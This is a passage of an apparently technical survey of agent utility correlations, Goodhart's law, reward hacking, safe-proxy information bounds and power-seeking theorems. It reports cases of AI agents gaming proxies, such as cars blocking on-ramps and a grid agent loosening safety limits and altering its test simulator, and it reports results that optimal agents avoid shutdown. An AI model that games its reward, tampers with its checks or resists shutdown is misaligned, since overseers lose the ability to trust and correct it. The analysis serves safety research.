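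Some recent work casts doubt on whether one utility function can represent a model's choices. In *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent*, Ford, Bahk and colleagues (2026) asked six models for numerical judgments about a person's preferences, such as how much the person would pay for an item. For flights, apartments and hotels, they found large inconsistencies that no single utility function could reproduce. These judgments don't directly measure the models' own preferences. *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (2026) argues that several rankings predict a model's choices better than one. If so, the correlation between two models may depend on which ranking the questions elicit from each.

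### What else can produce a high correlation

If a list includes both obviously good and obviously bad outcomes, almost any two agents that understand it will have highly correlated utilities. Suppose that, for both agents, half the outcomes are disasters with an average utility of −3 and half are benefits with an average of 3. Within each half, each agent's utilities have a standard deviation of 1 and are uncorrelated with the other's. The overall correlation is 9 / (9 + 1) = 0.9, although the agents agree only that benefits are better than disasters.

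Lists that repeat the same outcome in different quantities have a similar effect. *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* included outcomes in which different numbers of people or animals are saved. Within each group, the rank correlation between the number saved and the fitted utility averaged 0.9998. Any two models that prefer saving more lives to saving fewer will agree on every comparison within a group, even if they value the groups very differently.

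Two models may also make the same choices because they share answer habits. *The One-Word Census* (2026) asked 105 models questions that had many equally good one-word answers. For one question, 95% of all answers were "oak". When models avoided the most common answer, they often chose the same alternative: 91% of the condiments other than ketchup were "mustard". This agreement doesn't show that the models share a terminal goal, and the same kind of habit could make two models pick the same option in a forced choice where no option is clearly better.

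The census also suggests that similar post-training, the stage in which developers turn a text-predicting model into an assistant, makes models' answers more alike. The models that gave the most typical answers were heavily post-trained assistants from major developers, and the least typical were lightly post-trained or trained to play a persona. GPT, Gemini, Grok and Qwen models became more typical from one release to the next, but the trend reversed in Claude's fifth generation. High correlations between answers could mean that post-training gives models similar goals, or only that it teaches them to answer as people expect an assistant to.

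### Checks on a high correlation

An observer with data on many models can subtract each outcome's average utility across the models, then correlate what remains. Suppose ten models' utilities consist of a common profile, which accounts for 90% of the variance, and a private part unrelated to any other model's. Every pair has a correlation of 0.9 before the subtraction. Afterwards the correlation is −0.11 on average, because deviations from an average must sum to zero. With ten models, a correlation of −0.11 rather than 0 therefore indicates that two models are no more alike than models in general. But subtraction also removes any terminal goals that all the models really share. Subtracting the average human profile instead would show whether models share anything that people don't.

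**Comparing within categories** shows how much of an overall correlation comes from differences between categories. In the example of disasters and benefits, the correlation within each half is 0, so the 0.9 comes entirely from the difference between the halves. In practice, Trhlik and colleagues found an overall correlation of 0.96 but much lower correlations for human lives. Each category still needs enough outcomes to rule out chance.

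The observer should compare variation between models with variation within each model. If two models have a correlation of 0.93, and each has a correlation of 0.94 with itself when the test is repeated, the observer can hardly tell them apart. If each has a correlation of 0.99 with itself, the difference between them is small but real. To correct for noise, the observer can divide the correlation between the models by the square root of the product of their correlations with themselves. If both models have a correlation of 0.9 with themselves, a measured correlation of 0.72 becomes 0.8. Repeating the test in other contexts and with other methods would show how much of the agreement comes from the models rather than from one form of question. Zheng and colleagues ran each model ten times at each of two randomness settings, and found that some gave nearly identical rankings every time while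 others varied much more.

To separate means from ends, the observer can vary what each outcome is said to lead to. For example, two models might both want more computing power. If their utilities for it differ once the observer specifies that it will never be available for any task, they probably wanted it for different reasons.

When a model acts as an agent, its choices can have real effects, and researchers can observe which of the available outcomes it brings about. Such choices are harder to set up than a list of questions, but they test whether utilities fitted to the model's answers predict anything beyond its answers to similar questions.

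A correlation that stays high within categories, across contexts and when the outcomes' consequences change is much better evidence of shared terminal goals than a single high correlation across a mixed list of outcomes. However, none of these checks can prove that two models share terminal goals.

### Telling models that they are similar

*Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?* (Kundu, Tewolde and colleagues, 2026) examined what models do when they learn that they resemble another agent. Nine models played a single round of the prisoner's dilemma after reading a figure, from 0% to 100%, for their similarity to the other player. Without this figure, all except the older GPT-4o defected essentially every time.

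Six models always defected at a score of 0% and always cooperated once the score reached 60% to 80%. Of the other three, GPT-5.4 mini always defected. Claude Haiku 4.5 cooperated most often at a score of 80%, in 70% of trials, but never cooperated at higher scores. GPT-4o chose unpredictably at every score, and its cooperation increased only slowly as the score rose.

The players here are similar in how they make decisions, not necessarily in what they want. Suppose a player in a prisoner's dilemma with the earlier payoffs expects the other to make the same choice with probability p. Cooperating gives 3p on average, and defecting gives p + 5(1 − p), so cooperating is better if p is above 5/7, or about 71%. This reasoning is controversial because one player's choice doesn't cause the other's. It works even for two completely selfish players, and the models' written reasoning often followed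 it. They usually mentioned maximising their own payoff and rarely the total for both players. Cooperation in these experiments is therefore not evidence that the models share terminal goals or care about agents like themselves.

The models were also poor at judging whether a similarity score was informative. Gemini 3 Flash, Grok 4.20 and Qwen 3.5 27B cooperated even when they were told that the score was unavailable. In a further test, Kundu and colleagues told five models that the score came from one of ten sources, including moral questions, personality tests and random coin tosses. Only DeepSeek V4 Pro and Gemma 4 31B mostly ignored scores based on random numbers, and even they sometimes cooperated when such a score was 100%.

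Finally, Kundu and colleagues calculated real scores from how often the five models gave the same answers. With scores from moral or personality questions, the models achieved about 72% of the optimal welfare. With scores from a very difficult academic exam, on which their answers differed much more, they almost always defected. The same models therefore cooperated or defected depending on which test produced the score.

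## What a partial correlation is worth when one agent optimises

Suppose A chooses the outcome and H must accept it. A correlation describes how their utilities relate across all outcomes, but A will pick an extreme one, so H needs to know what the correlation implies about the outcomes A likes best. The same question arises when A is an AI system whose goal is a proxy, an imperfect stand-in for what H wants.

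### Choosing the best of 1,000 outcomes

In the simplest case, the two utilities follow a joint normal distribution with correlation ρ. If we measure each utility in standard deviations from its average, H's utility for an outcome equals ρ times A's utility plus a remainder that is independent of A's utility and averages 0. A's choice depends only on A's utilities, so the remainder still averages 0 for the chosen outcome, and H's expected utility is ρ times A's.

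The highest of 1,000 independent draws from a standard normal distribution is 3.24 on average, so if A picks its favourite of 1,000 outcomes, H's expected utility is 3.24ρ standard deviations above average.

| Correlation | H's expected utility | Chance that H gets a below-average outcome | Number of outcomes H would have to choose from to do as well alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 2.92 | under 0.1% | about 340 |
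| 0.5 | 1.62 | 3% | 12 |
| 0.2 | 0.65 | 25% | 2 or 3 |
| 0 | 0 | 50% | 1 |
| −0.5 | −1.62 | 97% | none |

When agent A chooses the outcome and its goals are independent of agent H's, H can expect an average outcome rather than a bad one. If the correlation is positive, H does better when A has more options. With a million outcomes, A's favourite is 4.86 standard deviations above average for A. At a correlation of 0.2, H can then expect an outcome 0.97 standard deviations above its own average, compared with 0.65 if A had only a thousand outcomes to choose from.

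In this model, H has a reason to want A to optimise less only if the correlation is negative. This assumes a normal distribution, under which the relation between the utilities is the same at the top of A's ranking as everywhere else. Under other distributions with the same correlation, H can get much less utility.

### Rare but very large errors

Goodhart's law is the observation that a measure tends to stop being a good measure once people aim for it. In *Catastrophic Goodhart*, Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) treat A's utility as H's utility plus an error, and show that whether the law applies can depend on how common very large errors are. A distribution is heavy-tailed if the probability of a value above x falls more slowly than any exponential as x grows. Financial returns are a familiar example.

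Suppose the error is independent of H's utility. If the error is heavy-tailed and H's utility has much lighter tails, H's expected utility returns to the average as A becomes more selective (the proof needs a slightly stronger condition than heavy tails). If the error's tails are light enough, as with a normal distribution, and H's utility has no upper bound, H's expected utility rises without limit. The results differ because an extreme sum of two heavy-tailed quantities usually comes from one extreme value rather than two fairly large ones. When only the error is heavy-tailed, the outcomes A likes best are almost always those with the largest errors.

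Suppose the error has the same variance as H's utility, which makes the correlation 0.71. The table compares normal errors with heavy-tailed ones, whose probability of exceeding x falls in proportion to 1/x³.

| Outcomes A accepts | H's expected utility with normal errors | H's expected utility with heavy-tailed errors |
|---|---|---|
| Best 1 in 10,000 | 2.80 | 0.31 |
| Best 1 in a million | 3.50 | 0.07 |

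Developers often try to limit such problems by keeping an AI system close to its earlier behaviour. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), they train a reward model on people's judgments and then train a language model to score well on it. They usually subtract from the score a penalty based on KL divergence, which measures how far the model's probability distribution over outputs is from its earlier one.

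Kwa and colleagues prove that when the reward is heavy-tailed under the old behaviour, some policies achieve an arbitrarily high average reward with a KL divergence arbitrarily close to 0. In the example above, outcomes that A values at more than 1,000 originally have a probability of about 1 in 10 billion. If A increases that to 1 in 1,000, its average utility rises by about 1.5 at a KL divergence of 0.02 bits, and H gains almost nothing. With normal errors, the same rise in average utility would require at least 0.81 bits.

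Kwa and colleagues also tested two reward models, with 1.4 and 7 billion parameters. The smaller model's rewards for 30,000 random texts looked roughly normally distributed, as did the larger model's rewards for 16,000 texts written by a language model. The larger model's rewards for random text were harder to classify. They also searched for texts with extreme rewards, but using the best of these 1% of the time would raise the average reward by only about 0.02, at a KL divergence of about 13 nats (19 bits). These results suggest that both models had light-tailed errors, but the search covered a tiny fraction of possible texts, and Kwa and colleagues warn that future reward models could differ.

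### Disagreement about the best outcomes

Light tails don't protect H if the errors are concentrated among the outcomes A rates highest. Suppose A has the same utilities as H for 1,000 outcomes, except that A swaps the values of H's favourite and least favourite. If the utilities are roughly normal, the correlation is still about 0.96, but A picks H's worst outcome.

Errors in A's utility can cause trouble even when they are unbiased. In an example from Kwa and colleagues, A's utility equals H's except for outcomes within one standard deviation of H's average, where A's utility also includes a normal error with a standard deviation of 2. The error averages 0 at every level of H's utility, and the correlation between the two utilities is 0.52. But the errors vary more than H's utility does, so as A becomes more selective, nearly all the outcomes it accepts come from this middle range, and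 H's expected utility approaches 1 instead of continuing to rise. Kwa and colleagues give the limit as 0, but it is 1 because A still favours the outcomes in this range that H likes more.

They think this kind of dependence, between a reward model's errors and the true reward, explains a finding about RLHF. Leo Gao and others found in 2023 that optimising a reward model too hard made true performance fall, which shouldn't happen if the errors are light-tailed and independent of the true reward. Some outputs may score highly because of features that also make them worse.

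### Correlated proxies and reward hacking

Reward hacking occurs when an AI system scores well on its proxy but badly on the true objective. *Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) defines it relative to a base policy, such as typical human behaviour or a language model before RLHF. A reward function counts as a proxy if it correlates positively with the true reward over the states and actions that the base policy produces, which act as the outcome weights. A policy optimised for the proxy is reward hacking if it earns less true reward than the base policy.

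Requiring a positive correlation excludes proxies such as the negative of the true reward, which was never a reasonable proxy. In one test, some self-driving cars share a road with human drivers. The true objective is to reduce total commuting time, and the proxy is average speed, which correlates with it under ordinary driving. But cars optimised for average speed learn to block the on-ramps, so traffic on the highway moves freely while the cars on the ramps wait indefinitely. Human drivers hardly ever block on-ramps, so the correlation under ordinary driving couldn't reveal the problem.

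Laidlaw and colleagues prove a lower bound on the true reward. If we treat the proxy as A's utility and the true reward as H's, and measure both gains from the base policy's average in standard deviations under that policy, then

H's gain ≥ (1/ρ) × [A's gain − √((1 − ρ²)χ²)].

The chi-squared divergence, χ², measures how far A's policy is from the base policy. It is the sum over outcomes of (p − q)²/q, where q is an outcome's probability under the base policy and p is its probability under A's. An outcome that is rare under the base policy but common under A's adds a lot to this sum. The bound doesn't apply if A's policy produces outcomes that the base policy never does.

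To see how strong the guarantee is, suppose the base policy picks an outcome at random, while A takes its favourite of n random outcomes. The chi-squared divergence is then n²/(2n − 1) − 1. If A's utility is normally distributed and the correlation is 0.9, the results are:

| Number of outcomes A chooses from | A's expected gain | H's expected gain if the utilities are jointly normal | H's guaranteed minimum |
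|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.56 | 0.51 | 0.35 |
| 10 | 1.54 | 1.38 | 0.71 |
| 50 | 2.25 | 2.02 | 0.11 |
| 100 | 2.51 | 2.26 | −0.61 |
| 1,000 | 3.24 | 2.92 | −7.2 |

The guarantee holds for any relation between the utilities that has this correlation, so the gap between the last two columns shows how much H relies on the assumption of joint normality. With a correlation of 0.5, the guaranteed minimum is negative when A chooses from more than five outcomes, and with 0.2 it is already slightly negative for two. A partial correlation on its own therefore protects H only against mild optimisation.

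As a remedy, Laidlaw and colleagues subtract a multiple of √χ² from the proxy reward during training. They compare how often the trained and base policies reach each state and take each action there, whereas the usual KL penalty compares only the actions chosen in each state. The difference matters when small changes add up. In a simulation of diabetes treatment, a policy that gave slightly less insulin at each step looked similar to the base policy but led to glucose levels far outside the healthy range.

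The table shows the median true reward over five training runs, using the best penalty strength for each method. Higher is better.

| Environment | Base policy | No penalty | KL penalty on actions | Chi-squared penalty on states and actions | Training on the true reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic (thousands) | −2.28 | −57.38 | −1.33 | −1.15 | −0.93 |
| Pandemic policy | −12.26 | −29.57 | −12.20 | −11.17 | −2.65 |
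| Glucose control (thousands) | −72.6 | −599.0 | −73.4 | −47.6 | −43.4 |
| RLHF | 16.37 | 9.16 | 16.81 | 16.94 | not tested |
| Tomato watering | 5.86 | 2.35 | 6.33 | 9.17 | 8.54 |

Optimising without a penalty led to reward hacking in all five environments, although every proxy correlated with the true reward under the base policy. The chi-squared penalty prevented reward hacking and did better than the usual penalty, though the difference for RLHF was small compared with the variation between runs. Choosing the best penalty strength required knowing the true reward, which a developer normally wouldn't know, but the chi-squared penalty worked over a wider range of strengths than the usual one.

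Caution can also give up most of the possible improvement, as in the pandemic results, where the chi-squared penalty captured only about a tenth of it. Laidlaw and colleagues prove that for any correlation strictly between 0 and 1, there are environments where some policy improves on the base policy for both H and A, but no policy has a guaranteed minimum above 0.

### When to stop optimising

Karwowski, Bai and colleagues (*Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning*, 2023) explain geometrically why H's reward can rise and then fall. They represent each policy by how often it takes each action in each state. The possible policies form a solid with flat faces, and each reward function is represented by the direction in which its reward increases fastest. The angle between two of these directions is one of the STARC measures described earlier.

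In a simple version, A and H walk together across a flat field. A wants to go east, and H wants to go 60° north of east. The cosine of the angle between these directions is 0.5, so H gains half a metre for each metre they walk east. They then reach a wall that runs 60° south of east. By following it, A still gains half a metre of eastward distance per metre walked. But the wall is at 120° to H's direction, so H now loses half a metre per metre. In general, each new constraint the optimiser reaches changes its direction, possibly to one that takes H further from its goal.

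This also gives a rule for when to stop. Suppose H knows only that the angle between the two goals is at most θ. Following a wall at an angle φ to A's direction could hurt H if φ + θ is more than 90°, or equivalently if cos φ < sin θ. A's rate of progress along the wall is cos φ times its rate in open ground, so A should stop when this ratio falls below sin θ. In the example the ratio falls to 0.5, which is less than sin 60° ≈ 0.87, so A should stop at the wall.

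Karwowski and colleagues tested this in small simulated environments with randomly generated pairs of reward functions. Without early stopping, the true reward rose and then fell in 19.3% of experiments. The stopping rule prevented every such fall, but it reduced the reward by between 10% and 44% on average, depending on the environment. The rule has to assume the worst goal within the angle θ, so it often stops while H is still gaining. If the true angle is larger than θ, the rule may not help. Using it therefore requires a reliable upper limit on the angle, not just a best estimate.

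### When an average outcome is worse than the status quo

An average outcome can be a disaster for H if the current situation is much better than average. Suppose it is 2 standard deviations above H's average. In the jointly normal case with 1,000 outcomes, the correlation between A's and H's goals would need to be at least 2/3.24, or 0.62, for A's choice to be an improvement. If the goals were independent, A's choice would leave H 2 standard deviations worse off on average.

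Marklund and colleagues build on this idea in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* by comparing an agent that maximises an uninformed reward function with one that follows an uninformed policy, which contains no information about the designer's preferences or the environment. A robot controlled by an untrained neural network has an uninformed policy, and it will probably fall over and lie there. A superintelligent robot that maximises the output of an untrained network knows just as little about what people want, but it can rearrange the world to get the highest score.

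Marklund and colleagues also imagine an agent that maintains the software for a power grid. Acting at random, it would struggle even to get a code change accepted. A very capable agent rewarded for reducing outages could loosen the safety limits that trigger protective shutdowns, then alter the simulator that tests its work. Outages would fall until there was a catastrophic blackout. In both examples, the agent is dangerous because it competently pursues the wrong goal.

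### How many bits a safe proxy needs

Their main theorem gives a lower bound on how much information a safe proxy must share with the true reward. True rewards lie between −1 and 1, and the agent knows the environment and maximises the proxy perfectly. Performance counts as catastrophic if the expected true reward is below a safety threshold V. If the proxy is safe, then

mutual information ≥ (1/p) × D,

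where D = V log₂(V/b) + (1 − V) log₂((1 − V)/(1 − b)).

The baseline term, b, is the average true reward from maximising the best uninformed reward function, plus half its standard deviation. The threshold V lies between b and the value of the best uninformed policy. D is the KL divergence between a coin that lands heads with probability V and one that lands heads with probability b. D grows as V rises or b falls, and roughly reflects how many bits it takes to identify a safe outcome.

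The other factor in the formula depends on p, the attainability of the most attainable outcome. An outcome's attainability is the highest probability of achieving it for an agent that knows its environment, averaged over the environments the agent might face. If p is small, identifying one safe outcome doesn't help much, because the agent probably can't achieve it. The proxy then has to identify about 1/p safe outcomes so that at least one is likely to be achievable.

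Suppose the safety threshold is 0.5, the baseline term is 0.01 and p is one in a million. Then

D = 0.5 × log₂(0.5/0.01) + 0.5 × log₂(0.5/0.99) ≈ 2.33 bits,

so a safe proxy needs at least 2.33 million bits, or about 290 kilobytes. This is less than many photographs. Attainability accounts for almost all of it, since with p = 1 the bound would be 2.33 bits. Lowering the baseline term from 0.01 to 0.0001 only raises D to 5.64 bits, but making outcomes a hundred times less attainable multiplies the bound by a hundred.

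Marklund and colleagues expect realistic figures to be far larger. In the power grid example, an outcome is a complete record of everything the agent will observe. Describing one might take terabytes, and they suggest that a proxy might have to cover millions or billions of them. But D depends on how rare safe outcomes are, not on the length of their descriptions. With a threshold of 0.5, D would reach one terabyte only if the baseline term were about 2 to the power of −16 trillion.

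Meeting the bound is necessary for safety but not sufficient. Mutual information has no sign, so a proxy that is negatively correlated with the designer's preferences could meet the bound. A proxy could also meet it if its bits encode irrelevant details of those preferences.

### Whether rewards are independent across outcomes

The theorem assumes that the true rewards of different outcomes are independent and have the same distribution. An agent that learned one blackout is bad would then learn nothing about another a minute later. Under this assumption, even a weak correlation between two goals requires a lot of information. If rewards are normally distributed and independent across a million outcomes, a proxy that has a correlation of 0.2 with the true reward shares about 29,000 bits with it. For a billion outcomes, a million-bit message could achieve a typical correlation of only about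 0.04.

Real preferences are much easier to summarise. For example, "keep the power on" covers an enormous number of outcomes in a few words. Marklund and colleagues acknowledge this limitation and prove a second version of the theorem, in which outcomes fall into known groups. Outcomes in the same group have the same reward, and rewards are independent across groups. The formula stays the same, except that p is now the attainability of the most attainable group, which is the chance that an informed agent can bring about some outcome in it.

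How much this helps depends on why outcomes are unattainable. Suppose each group contains a million outcomes, and each outcome is attainable in one environment in a million. Suppose also that the agent can achieve any attainable outcome with certainty. If all the outcomes in a group are attainable in the same environments, the group is no more attainable than a single outcome, and the bound remains 2.33 million bits. If they are attainable independently, the chance that at least one is attainable is 63%, and the bound falls to 3.7 bits.

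The first case requires similar outcomes to be attainable in exactly the same environments, which seems too strong. Marklund and colleagues argue for it because they expect similar outcomes to be about equally attainable, but a small change to the environment might rule out one precise sequence of sensor readings while leaving a nearly identical one possible. An agent can often keep the power on without being able to choose every reading. The theorem is therefore convincing for preferences with little structure, but it doesn't establish that a safe proxy for human preferences needs an impractical amount of information.

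Two other assumptions limit what the theorem shows. The true rewards must be independent of which distributions over outcomes are attainable, although people may well have learned to want things that are possible. The proxy must also depend only on outcomes and stay fixed after the designer specifies it. The theorem therefore doesn't cover an instruction to imitate what a person would do, because that evaluates actions directly. It also doesn't cover a system that keeps asking people about their preferences as it learns, which Marklund and colleagues consider a promising way to reduce the risk.

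### Making a poor proxy useful

Even a proxy with very little information can help if the agent doesn't optimise it too hard. Marklund and colleagues call this Goldilocks' Law. Their agent starts by choosing at random among the best uninformed policies, then shifts probability towards policies that score better on the proxy. A parameter called optimisation pressure controls how far it shifts. They prove that for any information limit above 0 bits, some proxy within that limit gives a better expected result than the best uninformed policy when optimised with some positive amount of pressure. This requires only that the uninformed policies sometimes differ in their actual results.

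The proof uses a proxy that adds independent normal noise to a small multiple of the true reward. Shrinking the multiple reduces the shared information as far as necessary. Near zero pressure, the expected true reward rises at a rate equal to this multiple times the average variance in true value among the uninformed policies. For example, if the multiple is 0.1 and the variance is 0.01, each unit of pressure initially adds about 0.001 to the expected true reward.

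If the agent optimises too hard, it leaves the familiar outcomes of the uninformed policies for whatever scores highest on a mostly random proxy, and H gets a close to average outcome. The theorem doesn't specify how much pressure is safe, and the gain may be tiny. Laidlaw and colleagues' penalty and Karwowski and colleagues' stopping rule can both be used to set a limit, but they require a correlation measured under the base policy or a reliable upper limit on the angle between the goals.

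## Why agents with independent goals may still compete

Two agents whose terminal goals have nothing to do with each other may still need the same money, land or computing power. Whether they compete depends on both what they want and which outcomes are possible.

### One budget, two unrelated goals

Suppose H and A share a computer. H's utility is x, the share of computing time that goes to modelling whales, and A's utility is y, the share that goes to modelling bridges. Neither cares about the other's project. If every pair of values between 0 and 1 has equal weight, knowing x doesn't help predict y, and their correlation is 0.

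But if the two projects use all of the computer's time, x + y = 1. Whenever x is above its average by some amount, y is below its average by the same amount, so their covariance is −Var(x). Since x and y have the same variance, their correlation over feasible outcomes is −Var(x)/Var(x) = −1. This differs from the correlation of 0 for the goals alone because it includes the effect of the shared budget.

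The conflict is weaker if some time can go unused. If all pairs with x + y ≤ 1 have equal weight, the correlation is −0.5. If ten projects divide all of the time and none has an advantage, the correlation between any two is only −0.11, the lower limit mentioned earlier for ten players.

The agents may also be able to change the total. As with the common and zero-sum parts of a game, the correlation is positive if the total, x + y, varies more than the difference, x − y. This could happen if H and A mostly decide together how many computers to buy and then divide the time roughly equally.

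Two agents can both benefit from compromise even when their utilities have a strong negative correlation. Suppose the first hours are worth the most, so that H's utility is √x and A's is √y. If the budget is fixed and every split is equally likely, the correlation is −0.93. But an even split is worth 0.71 to each agent, while a coin toss for the whole computer is worth 0.5, so both prefer the even split.

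### Trade between agents with unrelated goals

Now suppose H wants only timber but owns 10 tonnes of fish, while A wants only fish but owns 10 tonnes of timber. Each has a utility of 0, and a swap would give each a utility of 10. H's timber and A's fish can vary separately over all the ways to divide the goods, so the correlation between the agents' utilities is 0. If the agents swap one tonne at a time, each exchange raises both utilities by 1, so the correlation over the stages of the swap is 1.

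Agents can also gain from trade when their goals overlap. Suppose H values a tonne of timber at 3 and a tonne of fish at 1, and A values them the other way round. If H starts with 10 tonnes of fish and A with 10 tonnes of timber, swapping everything raises each agent's utility from 10 to 30. If all divisions of the goods are equally likely, the correlation between their utilities is −0.6. In general, if each agent values its preferred good at a and the other at b, the correlation is −2ab/(a² + b²). This is 0 if each agent cares only about its preferred good, and −1 if both value the two goods equally, in which case no swap can help both. Agents that want the same kinds of things for themselves therefore have more reason to compete and less to gain from trade.

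Trade also requires that each agent needs the other's consent. If A can simply take the fish, it has no reason to give H any timber in return. If timber is useful for building fishing boats, A also has a reason to keep all of it.

Agents can help each other without making a deal, but they may not learn to do so. In *The challenge of hidden gifts in multi-agent reinforcement learning*, Malenfant and Richards study actions that help another agent without its seeing them, such as a neighbour leaving a parking space free. In their grid task, each agent earns a reward for unlocking its own door, and the agents earn a larger collective reward only if they all unlock theirs.

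For example, suppose two agents, H and A, share one key. Each gets a reward of 1 if its own door opens, and a collective reward gives each an extra 2 if both doors open. If the three possible outcomes (only H's door opens, only A's does, or both do) are equally likely, the collective reward raises the correlation between the agents' rewards from −0.5 to 0.79. Passing on the key is now in both agents' interests, but they still have to discover this. Malenfant and Richards describe this difficulty as a problem of credit assignment, or working out which actions led to a reward.

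### Instrumental convergence

A's interest in timber for boats is an example of what Bostrom called instrumental convergence in 2012. He argued that some things, such as survival, resources and better technology, would help agents with a wide range of final goals in a wide range of situations, so many intelligent agents are likely to pursue them. Marvin Minsky, a founder of AI research, imagined an agent with the task of proving the Riemann hypothesis, a mathematical conjecture. It might turn the whole planet, including the people on it, into computing resources. The agent could use the matter that people need, so it would compete with them for it even without any hostility toward them.

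Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019) tried to make this claim precise in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*. They note that some researchers dismiss the claim as treating AI systems like people. They respond with theorems about any agent that maximises reward, in which the tendency to seek power comes from the structure of the environment.

They define power as the ability to achieve a range of goals, and measure it with a quantity called POWER:

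POWER(s, γ) = ((1 − γ)/γ) × average of [V*(s, γ) − R(s)].

The average is over reward functions R drawn from a chosen distribution, and V* is the highest discounted total reward the agent can get from state s under each R. Subtracting R(s) removes the reward for the current state, which the agent can no longer affect. The factor (1 − γ)/γ turns the total into an average per step, so POWER stays finite as the discount factor γ approaches 1.

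Suppose each state's reward is a separate random number between 0 and 1. A state the agent can never leave, such as being shut down, has a POWER of 1/2, because the agent can only get that state's reward, which averages 1/2. If the agent can either stay where it is or move to one other state and stay there, POWER is 2/3, the average of the higher of the two rewards. With n such states, each one step from the others, POWER is n/(n + 1).

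These figures depend on the distribution. If it contained only the goal of being shut down, the shutdown state would have the most POWER. Turner and colleagues therefore consider every way to reassign a given set of rewards to the states. In one small environment, an agent can shut down, enter a room on the left with one place to stay, or enter a room on the right with two. They prove that, for any reward function, avoiding shutdown maximizes long-run average reward in at least half of the reassignments. *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (2022) raises this to at least three quarters. The rough reason is that shutdown is one of four places to stay, so it is the best of them in only a quarter of the reassignments.

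POWER doesn't always predict what most agents will do. Turner and colleagues give an environment where moving to a state with high POWER is a detour under most reward functions. This can happen because POWER is an average, so enormous gains under a few reward functions can outweigh small losses under many. Their theorems concern one agent in a fixed environment. They conjecture that agents that care about the distant future tend to accumulate resources at other agents' expense, but they say that nobody yet understands formally when seeking POWER disempowers others.

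### Measuring POWER for two agents

With two agents, the best policy for each depends on what the other does, and a game can have several equilibria, so POWER might not have a unique value. Harris and Suo (2022), in *Instrumental convergence*, avoid this problem by training the agents one after the other. H stands for a human and A for a powerful AI. The procedure has five steps:

1. Choose a joint goal distribution and draw pairs of reward functions from it. Each function assigns a random number between 0 and 1 to every joint position, meaning every combination of where H is and where A is.
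2. For each of H's reward functions, find H's best policy while A moves at random.
3. Freeze H's policy and find the policy for A that earns the most under A's reward function.
4. For each joint position, calculate the average future reward each agent gets when both follow these policies. This is its POWER there.
5. Calculate the correlation between H's POWER and A's POWER across all joint positions.

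The order of training reflects an assumption that a powerful AI will learn so much faster than people that they will seem not to learn at all by comparison. H's policy is no longer optimal once A has learned, so H's POWER measures how well H does in conditions it didn't train for.

The procedure involves two correlations. The reward correlation, which is an input, describes the agents' terminal goals. The POWER correlation, which is the result, describes whether positions useful to one agent tend to be useful to the other.

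The simplest experiment placed two agents on a 3 by 3 grid. They could share a cell, so there were 81 joint positions and neither agent could block the other.

When both agents had the same reward function, the POWER correlation was exactly 1, because the agents always receive the same reward at the same time. H benefited more from A's freedom of movement than from its own. H's POWER was 0.914 with H in the centre and A in a corner, and 0.921 with H in a corner and A in the centre.

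When the reward functions were independent, the POWER correlation was about −0.5. H did best in the centre with A in a corner, and H's POWER fell as A's options increased. A also did best in the centre, but H's position barely affected it. Harris and Suo call this pattern instrumental misalignment by default.

For intermediate cases, the agents had identical reward functions with probability β and independent ones otherwise, which gives a reward correlation of β. The POWER correlation rose steadily with β and reached 0 when β was about 0.2.

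### The maze

The larger experiment used a maze with 31 cells, and the agents' reward functions were always independent. Harris and Suo compared agents with γ = 0.1, which value a reward two steps away at a hundredth of an immediate one, to agents with γ = 0.99, which value a reward 100 steps away at 37% of an immediate one. They also compared a version in which the agents could share a cell (961 joint positions) to one in which they couldn't (930).

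| | Agents can share a cell | Agents cannot share a cell |
|---|---|---|
| Short-sighted agents (γ = 0.1) | −0.54 | −0.45 |
| Far-sighted agents (γ = 0.99) | −0.32 | −0.45 |

Among short-sighted agents, the POWER correlation became less negative when the agents couldn't share a cell, even though they could then block each other. Under this rule, agents standing next to each other both have fewer options and therefore lower POWER, which offsets some of the conflict. In one example, H stays in the same place while A is either next to H in a corridor or further away at a junction. When the agents could share a cell, H's POWER was 0.680 with A in the corridor and 0.653 with A at the junction, where A had more options. When they couldn't, it was 0.640 and 0.651, so H was now better off with A at the junction.

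Among far-sighted agents, the ban made the correlation more negative. A's POWER was highest, and H's was low, when H was in the dead end in the maze's upper right corner and A was close enough to trap it there. Harris and Suo noticed that this effect appeared fairly abruptly at some value of γ above 0.9. An agent that puts little weight on the future gains little from a trap that takes several moves to produce a benefit.

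### How much of the result comes from the design

In the 3 by 3 grid, the negative correlation comes from how the experiment assigns rewards. Neither agent can block the other or use up anything the other needs, but each joint position has its own random rewards, so whenever A moves, H faces new rewards for every cell it could move to.

A game in which each agent moves once shows the mechanism. H chooses one of two rows, and A then chooses a cell in that row. Each cell gives each agent a separate random reward between 0 and 1. As in the experiments, H expects A to choose at random, so H picks the row where its own average reward is higher.

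| | H's average reward, independent goals | A's average reward, independent goals | Either agent's average reward, identical goals |
|---|---|---|---|
| A has one cell to choose from | 0.667 | 0.500 | 0.667 |
| A has two cells to choose from | 0.617 | 0.667 | 0.783 |

If each row has one cell, H gets the better of two random numbers. If each row has two, H can only choose the better of two averages, and averages vary less than single numbers, so the better one tends to be lower. A second cell therefore helps A and hurts H, although A has no interest in H's rewards and takes nothing from H. If A and H had identical goals, the second cell would help both.

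Suppose H's reward depends only on the row, as it would if H cared only about its own position. H then gets 0.667 however many cells A has, and the conflict disappears. Making the same change for both agents in the 3 by 3 grid would remove the conflict there too. H's POWER would depend only on H's position and A's only on A's, so the correlation between them over all 81 combinations would be exactly 0, as it was for x and y without a budget. The figure of −0.5 therefore applies to agents that each care about where both of them are, and doesn't show that two agents with unrelated interests in their own affairs will compete.

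The conflict in the one-move game also disappears if H can predict A. An H that knew which cell A would choose in each row could compare those two cells and would again get 0.667. H's score falls to 0.617 because it prepares for random moves and then meets an agent with a plan. People who share the world with AI systems would notice what those systems do and adjust, as long as the systems don't change too quickly. In a grid with many moves, adapting might recover only part of H's loss, so the experiments would have to be repeated with an H that keeps learning.

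Because the agents can't share a cell, they can block each other, which could produce competition even if each agent cared only about its own position. But part of A's gain from trapping H probably comes from the reward design, because A's rewards depend on where H is. If they depended only on A's own position, A would gain from trapping H only by keeping it out of the way. Rerunning the maze with such rewards would show how much of the −0.45 comes from blocking.

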